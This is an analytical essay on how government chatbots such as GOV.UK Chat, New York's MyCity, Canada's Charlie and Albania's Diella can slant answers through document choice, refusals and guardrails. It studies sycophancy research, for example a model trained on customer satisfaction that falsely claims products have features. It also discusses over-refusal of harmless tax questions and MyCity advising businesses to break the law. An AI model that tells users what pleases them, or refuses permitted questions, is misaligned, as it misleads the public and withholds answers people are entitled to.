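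The Government Digital Service's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* explains that the program's configuration lists the document types included in the search, and that developers can print this list with one command. To be included, a page must also be in English and still current. When a department withdraws a page, the software deletes it from the search index, according to the Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption*. Departments can therefore change the chatbot's answers by editing or withdrawing their own pages, without asking the chatbot's team. This is usually a strength, because outdated rules disappear quickly.

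The order of the results depends on weights as well as similarity of meaning. GDS reviewed every document type on GOV.UK and, with help from content design specialists, set weights to favour more current and relevant material. In an invented example, a technical notice about how the agency allocates tests scores 0.8 for similarity to the learner's question, and a how-to page about changing a test scores 0.6. If the software multiplies these scores by weights of 0.5 for technical notices and 1 for how-to pages, the notice falls to 0.4 and the how-to page, still at 0.6, comes first. GDS's actual weights and formula may be quite different.

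Favouring practical pages makes sense for most questions, since people who ask about a driving test usually want to take one. For questions about the government's record, the weights probably matter less than the decision to search only guidance. The National Audit Office, the state auditor, publishes its reports on its own website, so they are outside the index and changing the weights would not bring them up.

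### The check for political rhetoric

The Government Digital Service (GDS) decided to add the final check in July 2024, after testers of an early version exposed problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewriting the model's instructions, according to *Output guardrails* (2024). The team considered a separate check for each kind of forbidden content, which would have made it easier to see why the system had blocked an answer, but chose one combined check because it was faster and cheaper. At first, users were to get the same general message whichever rule an answer had broken. The team also planned to watch for false positives (acceptable answers blocked by mistake).

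By April 2026, the check was supposed to exclude personal data, advice on anything illegal and "political rhetoric", according to the Government Digital Service's (GDS) *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, though its list of categories ends in "etc." The model compares the draft answer with a set of numbered rules, which are in a private file. It returns "False" if the draft breaks none of them, or "True" with the numbers of the broken rules. GDS updated the document after the chatbot's release in March, so it is the best available evidence of how the public version handles political content.

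"Rhetoric" normally means persuasive or partisan language. The rule may apply only to sentences such as "The government is rescuing the driving-test system", and so protect the public from propaganda. But a language model could also apply it to "The auditor blamed the agency's poor planning", which only reports an official finding. The outcome depends on how GDS has worded the rule and which examples it gives the model.

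There is a similar uncertainty about how the Government Digital Service (GDS) judges new versions. Of its six criteria, four cover whether answers stick to GOV.UK content, get the facts right, include the necessary details and stay consistent. Another covers relevance and how often the chatbot answers at all. The last is "reputational safety", which GDS defines as "mitigating risks of inappropriate or inaccurate AI-generated content".

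Most of what this criterion covers is probably uncontroversial, such as insulting people or inventing a tax rule, but a true answer can also damage a reputation. If assessors counted true but embarrassing answers as inappropriate, a version that gave more of them would score worse and miss GDS's goal, which was for each new version to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on the others. There is no published evidence that assessors have done this, but the criterion's name makes it reasonable to ask them whether they have.

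### Public code, private prompts

British government services are expected to publish their new source code. In January 2025 GDS decided to publish most of the code for GOV.UK Chat but keep private the prompts and any settings that might harm its reputation. The prompts cover how the chatbot sorts questions, writes answers and checks them.

The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping the prompts private. Tests had shown that reading them would give a significant advantage to anyone trying to make the chatbot misbehave. GDS also worried about its reputation, because the prompts include inflammatory language as examples of what the chatbot must avoid. The private material came to about 80 kilobytes, or around 13,000 words if it were all ordinary English. GDS also planned to remove earlier traces of it from the code's public history.

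Outsiders can therefore study how the program passes a question from one step to the next and how pages enter the search index. They can't read the router's instructions, find out what counts as political rhetoric, or see whether either has changed. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also keeps private the questions and ideal answers it uses to test the chatbot, and the code it uses to find unintended responses, *govuk-chat-monitoring*. If a minister's office persuaded the team to add a rule against discussing driving-test delays, the team could do so without changing the public code.

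The security argument is serious, given how many people tried to trick the chatbot during the pilots. But it applies much more to the exact wording of the prompts than to a plain description of the categories. GDS could publish its definition of political rhetoric with a few harmless examples and let an auditor or a parliamentary committee read the rest in confidence.

Government departments already have a web interface for testing the chatbot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat*. This should help them find mistakes about their own services. But departments also have the most to lose from an honest answer about a failing service, so their testing can't replace testing by outsiders.

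### The Grenfell question and later tests

The clearest reported case of GOV.UK Chat refusing an embarrassing question comes from the web pilot. In a press test in November 2024, the chatbot reportedly would not say what the Grenfell Tower inquiry had found about government failures. The 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. The inquiry's final report, published two months before the test, found that central government had failed for decades to act properly on the danger of combustible materials in the walls of tall buildings.

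A refusal would be consistent with the guardrails the government had added against questions that might "force the chatbot to take a political position", as described in the UK government's *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*. But the pilot covered only business questions that GOV.UK pages could answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The system might have rejected a question about Grenfell as off topic, just as it would reject one about school holidays. It might also have found no suitable page, or blocked a draft answer at the final check. It is impossible to tell which of these happened without the exact question and the chatbot's reply.

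In tests since the launch, the chatbot has also refused questions that would not embarrass anyone. A writer for Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On her third attempt, it said that the response did not meet its content guidelines because it might be unclear, be misleading or amount to professional advice. She reworded the question and still got no answer. The different messages suggest that the router stopped her first attempts and the final check stopped the third.

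The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for taxpayers who cannot afford an adviser, found that the chatbot sometimes answered too confidently (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). When testers asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The chatbot correctly answered a question about bank interest, explaining when savers must register for a tax return.

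Neither organisation reported asking about a government failure, and nobody appears to have published a test of such questions since the launch. The inheritance-tax refusals are relevant to the Grenfell case because a system that often refuses harmless questions will also refuse some embarrassing ones by accident. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot protects the government. It would be better to compare how often the chatbot refuses similar questions whose answers favour or embarrass the government.

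### How refusals can create slant

If those refusal rates differ, a chatbot can be slanted without giving any false answers. In an invented example, a chatbot is asked 100 factual questions about public services, and the true answer favours the government for 50 of them. The chatbot refuses 5 of those 50 and 30 of the other 50.

| | Answer favours the government | Answer does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
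| Asked | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Refused | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Answered | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Of the 65 answers that users receive, 45 (69%) favour the government. The share would have been 50% if the chatbot had answered every question. All 65 answers could still be factually correct.

The slant depends much more on the difference between the two refusal rates than on the total number of refusals. If the chatbot refused 20 questions of each kind, it would refuse more in total, but 30 of its 60 answers would be favourable, so the balance would stay at 50%. When the questions are evenly split, the favourable share equals the answer rate for favourable questions divided by the sum of both answer rates. In the example, that is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%.

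The figures in the table could arise without anyone intending a bias. Suppose GDS instructed the router to decline every question that sounds political, whichever side the answer would help. "Why did the agency miss its target again?" sounds like an attack, so the router would be more likely to decline it than "How many driving examiners did the agency hire this year?", which sounds like a request for a number. If the model classifies 5 of the favourable questions and 30 of the unfavourable ones as political, the rule produces exactly the figures in the table.

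GDS's headline measures would not show whether the chatbot refuses one kind of question more often than others. The 90% accuracy score covers only the answers the chatbot gives. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions, but that figure leaves out everything GDS considered out of scope. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of the 2,670 people asked. Its published results do not break down refusals by subject.

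The terms of use in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) promise "all reasonable endeavours" to keep answers free from bias. A chatbot could meet that standard in every answer it gave and still produce the 69% figure.

The numbers are invented, and no public data would allow anyone to calculate how slanted GOV.UK Chat is. The effect on one person is smaller than the percentage may make it seem, because most people ask only a question or two, and someone who gets a refusal at least knows that the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. The slant is in what the public as a whole receives, since people whose questions suit the government get an official answer in seconds, while many of the others have to go and find one.

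### Whether to refuse political questions

There are still good reasons for an official chatbot to decline some political questions, including predictability. If GDS published a clear rule that the chatbot explains services and stays out of party politics, users would know what to expect and could complain when it broke the rule. Without such a rule, the chatbot might summarise a party's housing policy for one user and refuse another who phrased the question differently.

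The officials who run the chatbot must also be impartial themselves. They cannot read each answer before it goes out, so a clumsy summary of an opposition policy would reach the public under the government's name. At 90% accuracy, roughly one answer in ten falls short in some way, often because it answers only part of the question. This is more serious for political questions than for questions about passports, because an incomplete answer about a party's tax plans in the week before an election could look like interference.

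Refusal also protects the chatbot from misuse, because ministers cannot ask it to explain their policies more favourably if it does not explain them at all. But refusal can suit a government, as it may have when America.gov stopped answering some political questions.

These arguments are persuasive for opinions and disputes between parties, but much less persuasive for the Grenfell question. The prime minister announced that inquiry the morning after the fire and set its terms of reference on the recommendation of its chairman, a former appeal judge. It worked under the Inquiries Act 2005, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry*. Its findings are public, and the government accepted them in February 2025. A chatbot that reported them now would be repeating a position that ministers have already taken.

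The chatbot would still need to report the Grenfell findings carefully. An inquiry under the 2005 Act has no power to decide anyone's civil or criminal liability, so the chatbot should write "the inquiry found" and avoid implying guilt. It may not do this reliably. When LITRG's testers asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment, the answer began with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking whether total income was over the threshold. That answer could have misled a reader who stopped at the first line, and a summary of the Grenfell findings could mislead readers in the same way.

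For sensitive reports, it may be safer for the chatbot to show the inquiry's own summary, or just a link. GDS already wants the router to offer people "a constructive way forward" when the chatbot cannot help. If someone asked about Grenfell, the chatbot could say that it does not summarise inquiries and link to the final report. It could give the learner driver a link to the auditor's report in the same way. Officials would have to decide in advance which reports to handle this way, and link to critical reports as readily as to those that praise the government.

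## Answering from official documents about rights, failing services and corruption

The people who choose the documents a chatbot searches, including the critical reports it links to, largely decide which government failures it can mention. GOV.UK Chat, for example, searches only guidance, so it leaves out the state auditor's reports.

Guidance describes how a service should work, including who qualifies, which form to fill in and how long a decision should take. Evidence of how the service works in practice comes from other sources. Most democracies publish them all, but seldom on the page that tells people how to apply. Statisticians publish actual waiting times, and auditors look for the causes. Ombudsmen investigate complaints against public bodies and decide whether an agency treated someone badly. Courts decide whether it broke the law, and public inquiries examine the worst failures,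 often years later.

### One late payment, five answers

In Canada, the tax agency also pays family benefits. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes how hard the agency is to reach by phone. If a parent asked a chatbot, "My child benefit is late. Why can't I get through to anyone?", the answer would depend on which documents the chatbot searched.

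| Documents searched | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Guidance | You can check your benefit in the online portal or call the benefits line. The agency aims to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes. |
| Ministers' statements | The agency is working to address problems at its call centres. Ministers announced a 100-day improvement plan in September. |
| Performance figures | In 2024–25, 14% of benefit calls reached an agent within 15 minutes. The average wait was almost 36 minutes. |
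| Audit report | Calls to the agency rose by 30% in a year while the number of agents fell by 22%. The phone system also sent 901,000 benefit calls to automated services without offering an agent. |
| Ombudsman's rulings | In a similar case, the ombudsman found the delay unreasonable and recommended compensation. You can complain free of charge. |

The ombudsman's ruling is invented, but the other answers use real figures and statements. The ministers' answer follows the Canada Revenue Agency's *Question Period Note* (2025), a set of suggested replies for the finance minister to use in Parliament. The note does concede that the service has problems.

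The first answer may be the most useful to a parent who only wants the money. But it gives the target without the result, so it suggests a wait of about 15 minutes when the average was more than twice that. It also leaves out the target's history. In 2017 the agency aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and it managed this partly by blocking many calls. It later adopted the easier target, which it met in only one year between 2019–20 and 2024–25.

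Performance figures can also make an agency look better than it is. The tax agency has reported accuracy and call quality of over 87% since 2019, but when auditors phoned with general questions about individual taxes, only 17% of the answers were accurate. The two figures measure different things, because the agency's reviewers listened to recordings of all kinds of calls, and only about a fifth of calls are general. In a sample of recordings, the auditors rated 98% of answers about callers' own benefits as accurate. A chatbot could truthfully quote any of these figures, but each would give a different impression of the same call centres.

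Adding more documents from the same agency would not necessarily help. In the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), officials told Parliament that their newer, generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 webpages, up from 6,000. That should improve its answers about tax, but the auditor general publishes on a separate website. A search limited to the agency's pages could therefore find the ministers' reply to the audit, *The Minister of Finance and National Revenue and the Secretary of State* (2025), but not the audit itself.

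One good reason to start with guidance is that it contains the rules that apply today, while an audit covers a past period. The figures for 2024–25 could also mislead someone who called after the agency had hired more staff, and a language model might mistake an auditor's recommendation for a rule. Giving the date and author of each figure would solve most of these problems.

Guidance carries a similar risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* is mainly about officials' own use of chatbots, but it lists a tendency to present institutional assumptions as neutral facts. In the Canadian case, a model might drop the words "the agency aims to" and tell the parent that agents answer within 15 minutes.

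### Simple answers to unsettled law

People ask government chatbots about their rights more often than about an agency's record. The guidance that seems the obvious source for answers about rights is a summary of the law, and the agency that writes it may have a stake in how people read that law.

In *Automated Agencies*, the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky (2023) examined the tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law to the public, and conducted ten interviews with officials in 2021. They found that the tools sometimes presented unsettled law as clear, added the agency's own interpretation and left out exceptions. They call this "simplexity", which occurs when the government explains a complicated law in simple terms without mentioning the complications or changing the law to remove them.

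Many of their examples come from the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It is simpler than a modern chatbot because it is an online questionnaire where people choose from set answers. It receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year. Many people have little alternative, since the agency's phone staff answered only 11% of calls in 2021.

In one example, a car salesman wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree from his taxable income. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum requirements of his job, and he answers no. After a few more questions, it tells him that the cost is deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, but the tool doesn't mention this or ask why he wants the degree.

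In another example, a student has a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and attend fundraising events. Her parents enter the whole scholarship as payment for services, which seems a reasonable reading of the university's letter. The tool then classifies it as taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student cannot take part. The tool has no question about this, so the family might pay tax they do not owe.

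An answer can also mislead by being too narrow. Emma, the US immigration agency's chatbot, matches typed questions to answers that officials wrote in advance. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. That is correct, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. That warning was on another page, several clicks away.

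Simplification can favour either side. The salesman's answer was more generous than the position the government has taken in court, while the swimmer's would bring the government extra tax. Blank and Osofsky found more examples of both, but they chose cases to illustrate the problem rather than at random, so their work cannot show which is more common.

Someone with an accountant can discover the exception for athletic scholarships, while someone without one will probably accept the tool's answer. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, makes a similar point that simplified guidance can treat different types of taxpayer unequally. An earlier article, *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2021), considered adding warnings and references to the formal law.

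Officials kept answers short because their own tests had shown that users did not read long ones. They were also very confident in the content. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it, so any error had to come from the tool matching a question to the wrong answer. By that standard, a misleading sentence counts as accurate if the agency has approved it.

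*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025), the professors' later book chapter, describes research that ran from 2019 to 2023. The officials they interviewed in 2021 were not using AI that wrote its own answers. A language model could do better by asking follow-up questions about the scholarship, but it could also introduce errors that no official had approved. If it searches only plain-language guidance, the exceptions may already be missing from all the text it retrieves.

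### After relying on a wrong answer

A citizen who follows a tool's wrong advice usually bears the consequences. If the IRS audited the car salesman and rejected his deduction, the tool's answer would not bind the agency. American courts have held that informal guidance cannot change the meaning of tax law.

He might also face a penalty for negligence. He could defend himself by showing a reasonable basis for the claim, but it must rest on a source from an official list, which includes neither the tool nor the rest of the IRS website. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025), a response to Blank and Osofsky's book, also starts from the position that people misled by informal guidance have little legal relief.

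It could also be difficult to prove what the tool had told him, because none of the agencies in the study kept a public archive of past answers. The tool's answer is often the only version of the law that users have, since most cannot afford a lawyer to check it, although some officials argued that people did not really rely on the tools because they only offered general information.

Blank and Osofsky recommend letting people download a record of their exchange and use it as a defence against penalties. Agencies would also publish an archive explaining each change. People who reasonably relied on a statement could hold the agency to it if the statement did not depend on anything the user had entered. Answers based on the user's details would protect against penalties but would not bind the agency, which makes sense because the agency cannot know whether those details were right.

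The main argument against binding agencies to what a tool says is that one error could cost the public a great deal of money. An agency might respond by hedging every answer until it was useless, or by closing the tool. Protecting taxpayers from penalties is easier to defend, because they still pay the tax they owe. A downloadable record would matter even more with a language model, which may answer the same question differently the next day.

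### Measured errors in New York and Canada

New York City's MyCity chatbot made much cruder mistakes. The city launched it in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to explain rules to business owners. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it confidently advised people to break the law.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It could not correctly state the minimum wage, and it told businesses they could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020. Nobody knows how many business owners and landlords followed its advice, but much of the harm would have fallen on people who had never used the chatbot, such as waiters, tenants and customers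 without bank cards.

Within days of the first report, the city decided to leave the chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world use to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. It also told users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice, even though the chatbot's purpose was to tell businesses what the law required.

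Adams's administration, which built the chatbot, kept it online for almost two years after the first report. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, who could blame the failure on Adams, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, about five weeks into Mamdani's term.

The wider MyCity programme was supposed to let residents apply for services in one place. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) found that, after more than four years and $100 million, residents still could not apply for benefits through a single form. A chatbot answering from the programme's launch material would have described the promised service rather than the one residents had.

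Canada's auditors tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, alongside its call centres. Charlie answered two of their six tax questions correctly, while publicly available AI chatbots answered five. Charlie's replies also tended to be brief and gave little context.

Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that an official source can be less reliable than a commercial one. It doesn't show that official documents were the cause. Charlie used fixed rules, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), and lacked the flexibility of the systems that outperformed it. The agency's staff also did badly. In the auditors' test calls, about 55% of their answers on benefits and business taxes were accurate.

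### Telling plain error from bias

None of these mistakes looks like an attempt to protect a government. New York gained nothing from a chatbot that contradicted the city's own laws. The chatbot's published errors mostly favoured the business owner asking the question, although reporters chose the most striking examples. In the Canadian test, the auditors reported how many answers were right, which doesn't show whether the wrong ones helped the agency.

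To distinguish bias from plain error, testers need to know whether the wrong answers tend to err in one direction. Suppose they ask a chatbot how much benefit various families can claim, and it gets 20 answers wrong. If 11 are too low and 9 too high, there is no sign of bias, because even if errors were equally likely in each direction, 11 or more would be too low in about two tests out of five. If 18 are too low, chance is a poor explanation, because 18 or more would be too low in only about one test in 5,000.

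Even then, the effect may be unintended. If guidance writers leave out the exceptions that entitle some families to more money, a chatbot that follows the guidance closely will understate what those families can claim. The government would save money at their expense, just as if someone had ordered the chatbot to discourage claims. But in this case the remedy would be to correct the guidance, because a better language model would repeat the same omissions.

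Counting wrong answers would also miss omissions. The guidance answer to the Canadian parent leaves facts out but contains no false statement, so testers have to check for missing facts too.

### When officials rewrite the pages

These examples assume that officials want their pages to be accurate. Since 2025 the US government has published claims on several federal sites that depart from the scientific evidence. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, gives examples in *Government's historic role as trusted information source is under threat*:

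- The covid.gov site attributes the virus most probably to a Chinese laboratory, although scientists are deeply divided over its origin.
- A report on the Energy Department's climate page concludes that human influence on the climate is relatively small, which conflicts sharply with the scientific consensus.
- The vaccine safety page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, rejects the conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism as not "evidence-based".
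- The Department of Homeland Security claimed that nearly two million undocumented migrants had "self-deported" in a year, a figure that mystifies researchers.

A change like the CDC's could reach a chatbot's users as soon as the software updates its index. A model that had to rely only on official pages would answer no to "Do vaccines cause autism?" while the index held the old text. After the update, it would repeat the new claim, even if it had learned in training that large studies found no link.

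The usual checks would not catch the problem. A guardrail that compares a draft answer with its sources would find that they agree, and an evaluation that measures accuracy by agreement with official text would record no decline. This conclusion follows from how retrieval works, not from tests of any particular chatbot. A model might still offset the problem by adding information from its training.

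A chatbot can also give muddled answers when an agency rewrites a page. When the CDC changed its page in November 2025, it kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk, because of an agreement with the chairman of a Senate committee. A search program that divides pages at their headings could give the model a passage whose title contradicts its text.

An elected government is entitled to change its policies, and its chatbot should report the new ones. If the health department stops recommending a vaccine, the chatbot has to say so. But whether the vaccine causes autism is a question of evidence, and an election does not change the answer. The origin of covid-19 is a harder case because the evidence is disputed. A neutral answer would describe the disagreement and give the government's view as one position in it.

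The migration figure matters most for neutrality toward the deployer because it describes the government's own success. A chatbot that repeated it with a link to the department's website would appear well sourced. A user would notice the problem only if they knew that independent researchers could not explain the number.

It would help to keep old versions of pages and to show users when officials last changed the text behind an answer. But only people who check the old versions would see what had changed. The chatbot would be safer if it drew on documents from several bodies that no single minister controls, and told users when those bodies disagree.

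### When official figures contradict politicians

Official documents can also embarrass a government when they come from someone it doesn't control. Canada's auditor general reports to Parliament, and New York City's comptroller is elected separately from the mayor. America.gov's answers drew on official statistics and contradicted some of President Trump's claims, but the answers later changed.

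Statistics are especially useful because they let a chatbot correct a politician without judging the politician's motives. Suppose a minister claims that the government has halved the wait for disability benefits, but the statistics office reports a fall from 20 weeks to 16. The chatbot can give both figures, and it can give the same figures if an opposition leader claims that the wait has doubled.

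But statistics seldom explain why a waiting time has changed, and the choice of starting date can make the same record look like success or failure. Their reliability also depends on the independence of the people who compile them. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics within hours of a weak jobs report. A government can also stop collecting a figure, which would leave the chatbot with nothing current to report.

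### Corruption and Albania's Diella

Questions about corruption are even harder for a chatbot that answers from documents, because a court may take years to reach a verdict. Waiting for the verdict would leave the chatbot silent when the public most wants to know, but searching news reports could lead it to repeat a rumour in the government's name. It can instead rely on announcements by prosecutors and courts, provided it updates its answer as the case proceeds.

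Albania's government chatbot, Diella, started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it helped people find documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", the German broadcaster DW reported. Observers regard the appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin. A decree made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, the Nigerian broadcaster Channels TV reported.

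Diella's role in tenders is unclear. By August 2026 the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee them. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had begun making decisions on its own. For now, it is best understood as a government chatbot, despite its title.

AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, also manages the state's digital systems. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors carried out an operation against an alleged criminal network at the top of the agency. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director.

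IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. Prosecutors have charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but by August they had not indicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The agency was still under investigation in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

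If someone asked Diella, "Is the agency that runs you under investigation for corruption?", a neutral answer in August 2026 might have been:

> Yes. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. They have charged the director and deputy director but have not indicted anyone, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The development of this assistant is not among the tenders under suspicion.

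Nobody appears to have published a test of what Diella says on the subject. When DW reported on Diella in October 2025, the government had given no details of its training data, code or supervision.

After the arrests, the *New York Times* asked, in an article that Alfapress reprinted, whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. That is possible, but Diella might miss the case even without that instruction. If it searches only e-Albania's pages about permits and certificates, it will find nothing from the prosecutors.

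An expert quoted in the same article said the government had not interfered in the investigation. In remarks on the Albanian government's website, Rama told the agency's staff that they could not claim to be beyond investigation. If Diella's documents included that speech and the prosecutors' announcements, Diella could confirm the investigation without contradicting the prime minister. A fair test would also include a question about a case at the same stage against an opposition politician.

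## Sycophancy toward the user and deference to the deployer

A chatbot could give a distorted account of the prosecutors' announcements even if they are among its documents, because the language model's output determines which facts the user sees first and which are left out. The distortion could come from sycophancy, which shifts answers toward what the user seems to believe, or from deference to the deployer, which shifts them toward the interests of whoever operates the chatbot, with or without an instruction to do so. The evidence on both comes from commercial models, mostly in laboratory tests, and has to be applied to government chatbots with care.

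### How training rewards agreement

After training a language model on a large body of text, developers usually refine it with human ratings. People choose the better of two answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters cannot check every fact, and they tend to like answers that confirm their own opinions. If they choose the agreeable answer even slightly more often than an equally good one that contradicts them, the second model will score agreement higher, and training will make the language model more agreeable.

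*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants it tested, and showed that both people and the models used to score answers sometimes rated a well-written agreeable answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

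Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured the effect of such training in a simulated shop. A small model, Llama-3-8b, told customers whether the cheapest of three products had a feature they wanted. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When it had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues concluded that the model's claims no longer reflected its estimates of the truth, although those estimates had not become much worse.

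A government could repeat this mistake with good intentions. A parent waiting for a late benefit would probably rate "Your payment should arrive soon" above "The average delay is seven weeks", so a chatbot tuned on satisfaction ratings would drift toward the reassuring answer. That answer would favour the government, but only because good news about a public service usually pleases the person waiting for it.

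### Measuring sycophancy

The simplest test counts how many correct answers a model drops when a user objects. Suppose a tester asks 200 factual questions and the model gets 160 right. The tester replies to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model abandons 40 of the 160 correct answers (25%). The tester also needs to know what happened to the 40 answers that were originally wrong. If the model corrected 30 of them, the objection was partly useful as a prompt to check again. If it changed only 10 (also 25%), it was changing its answers at the same rate whether or not they had been right.

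Many questions have no single correct answer for a chatbot to abandon, so researchers also compare chatbots with people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. The study found that chatbots endorsed users almost 50% more often than people judging the same situations did. If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, for example, chatbots would do so in nearly 60. Users also trusted the agreeable chatbots more and preferred them. But the study concerned personal matters such as quarrels, where the chatbot hears only one side, and the gap might be smaller for a question about a published waiting time.

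Newer models are still sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, and found that they often gave in. Of the failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, partly because a long conversation has more later replies than first ones. This suggests that a government chatbot has fewer chances to be sycophantic if its users ask only a question or two.

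The same study tested a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, so an operator can reduce it without retraining the model. But seven of the eight also more often withheld support that the user deserved, and the effect was sometimes severe. A government chatbot with such a prompt might argue with a parent who had good reason to complain about a late payment.

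There is also some evidence that sycophancy does less damage than people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, from investing to supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than such people did without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite.

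This is probably because even flattering answers contained useful information, and regular users had learned to allow for the flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence shrank, and participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This qualifies the finding in *Science* that people prefer agreeable chatbots, since they may like agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as theirs, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

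### Loyal and suspicious citizens

Sycophancy can favour the government or its critics, depending on the user's opinion. Suppose two Albanians ask Diella about the investigation into AKSHI. One writes, "Those crooks stole millions, didn't they?" The other writes, "This is just a smear against a good government, isn't it?" Both should get the same account of the allegations and how far the case has gone. A sycophantic chatbot would tell the first that the officials are corrupt and the second that there is little to worry about.

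Tests on American political questions show how large such differences can be. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short factual account containing evidence for both sides. They asked 13 models to comment on each account, sometimes adding a left-wing or right-wing opinion from the user. Three AI judges scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

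Most models moved toward the stated opinion, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.3's replies to right-wing and left-wing users were 10.3 points apart, while Qwen3's were 1.1 apart. Kimi K2.5 moved the other way, leaning left when the user leaned right. When users stated an opinion, the share of replies that omitted one side's facts or arguments also rose, from 9% to 28%. A government chatbot that did this might never tell a loyal user about the auditor's report, or a suspicious user that the agency had since hired more staff.

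When the prompt described a user's political type and demographic background but no opinion, all 13 models still shifted toward the view they associated with that type. The models that reacted most to these descriptions tended to react least to stated opinions. Governments hold a great deal of information about citizens, and if a government chatbot received a user's age, address or benefit history, its answers might shift even when the question was neutral.

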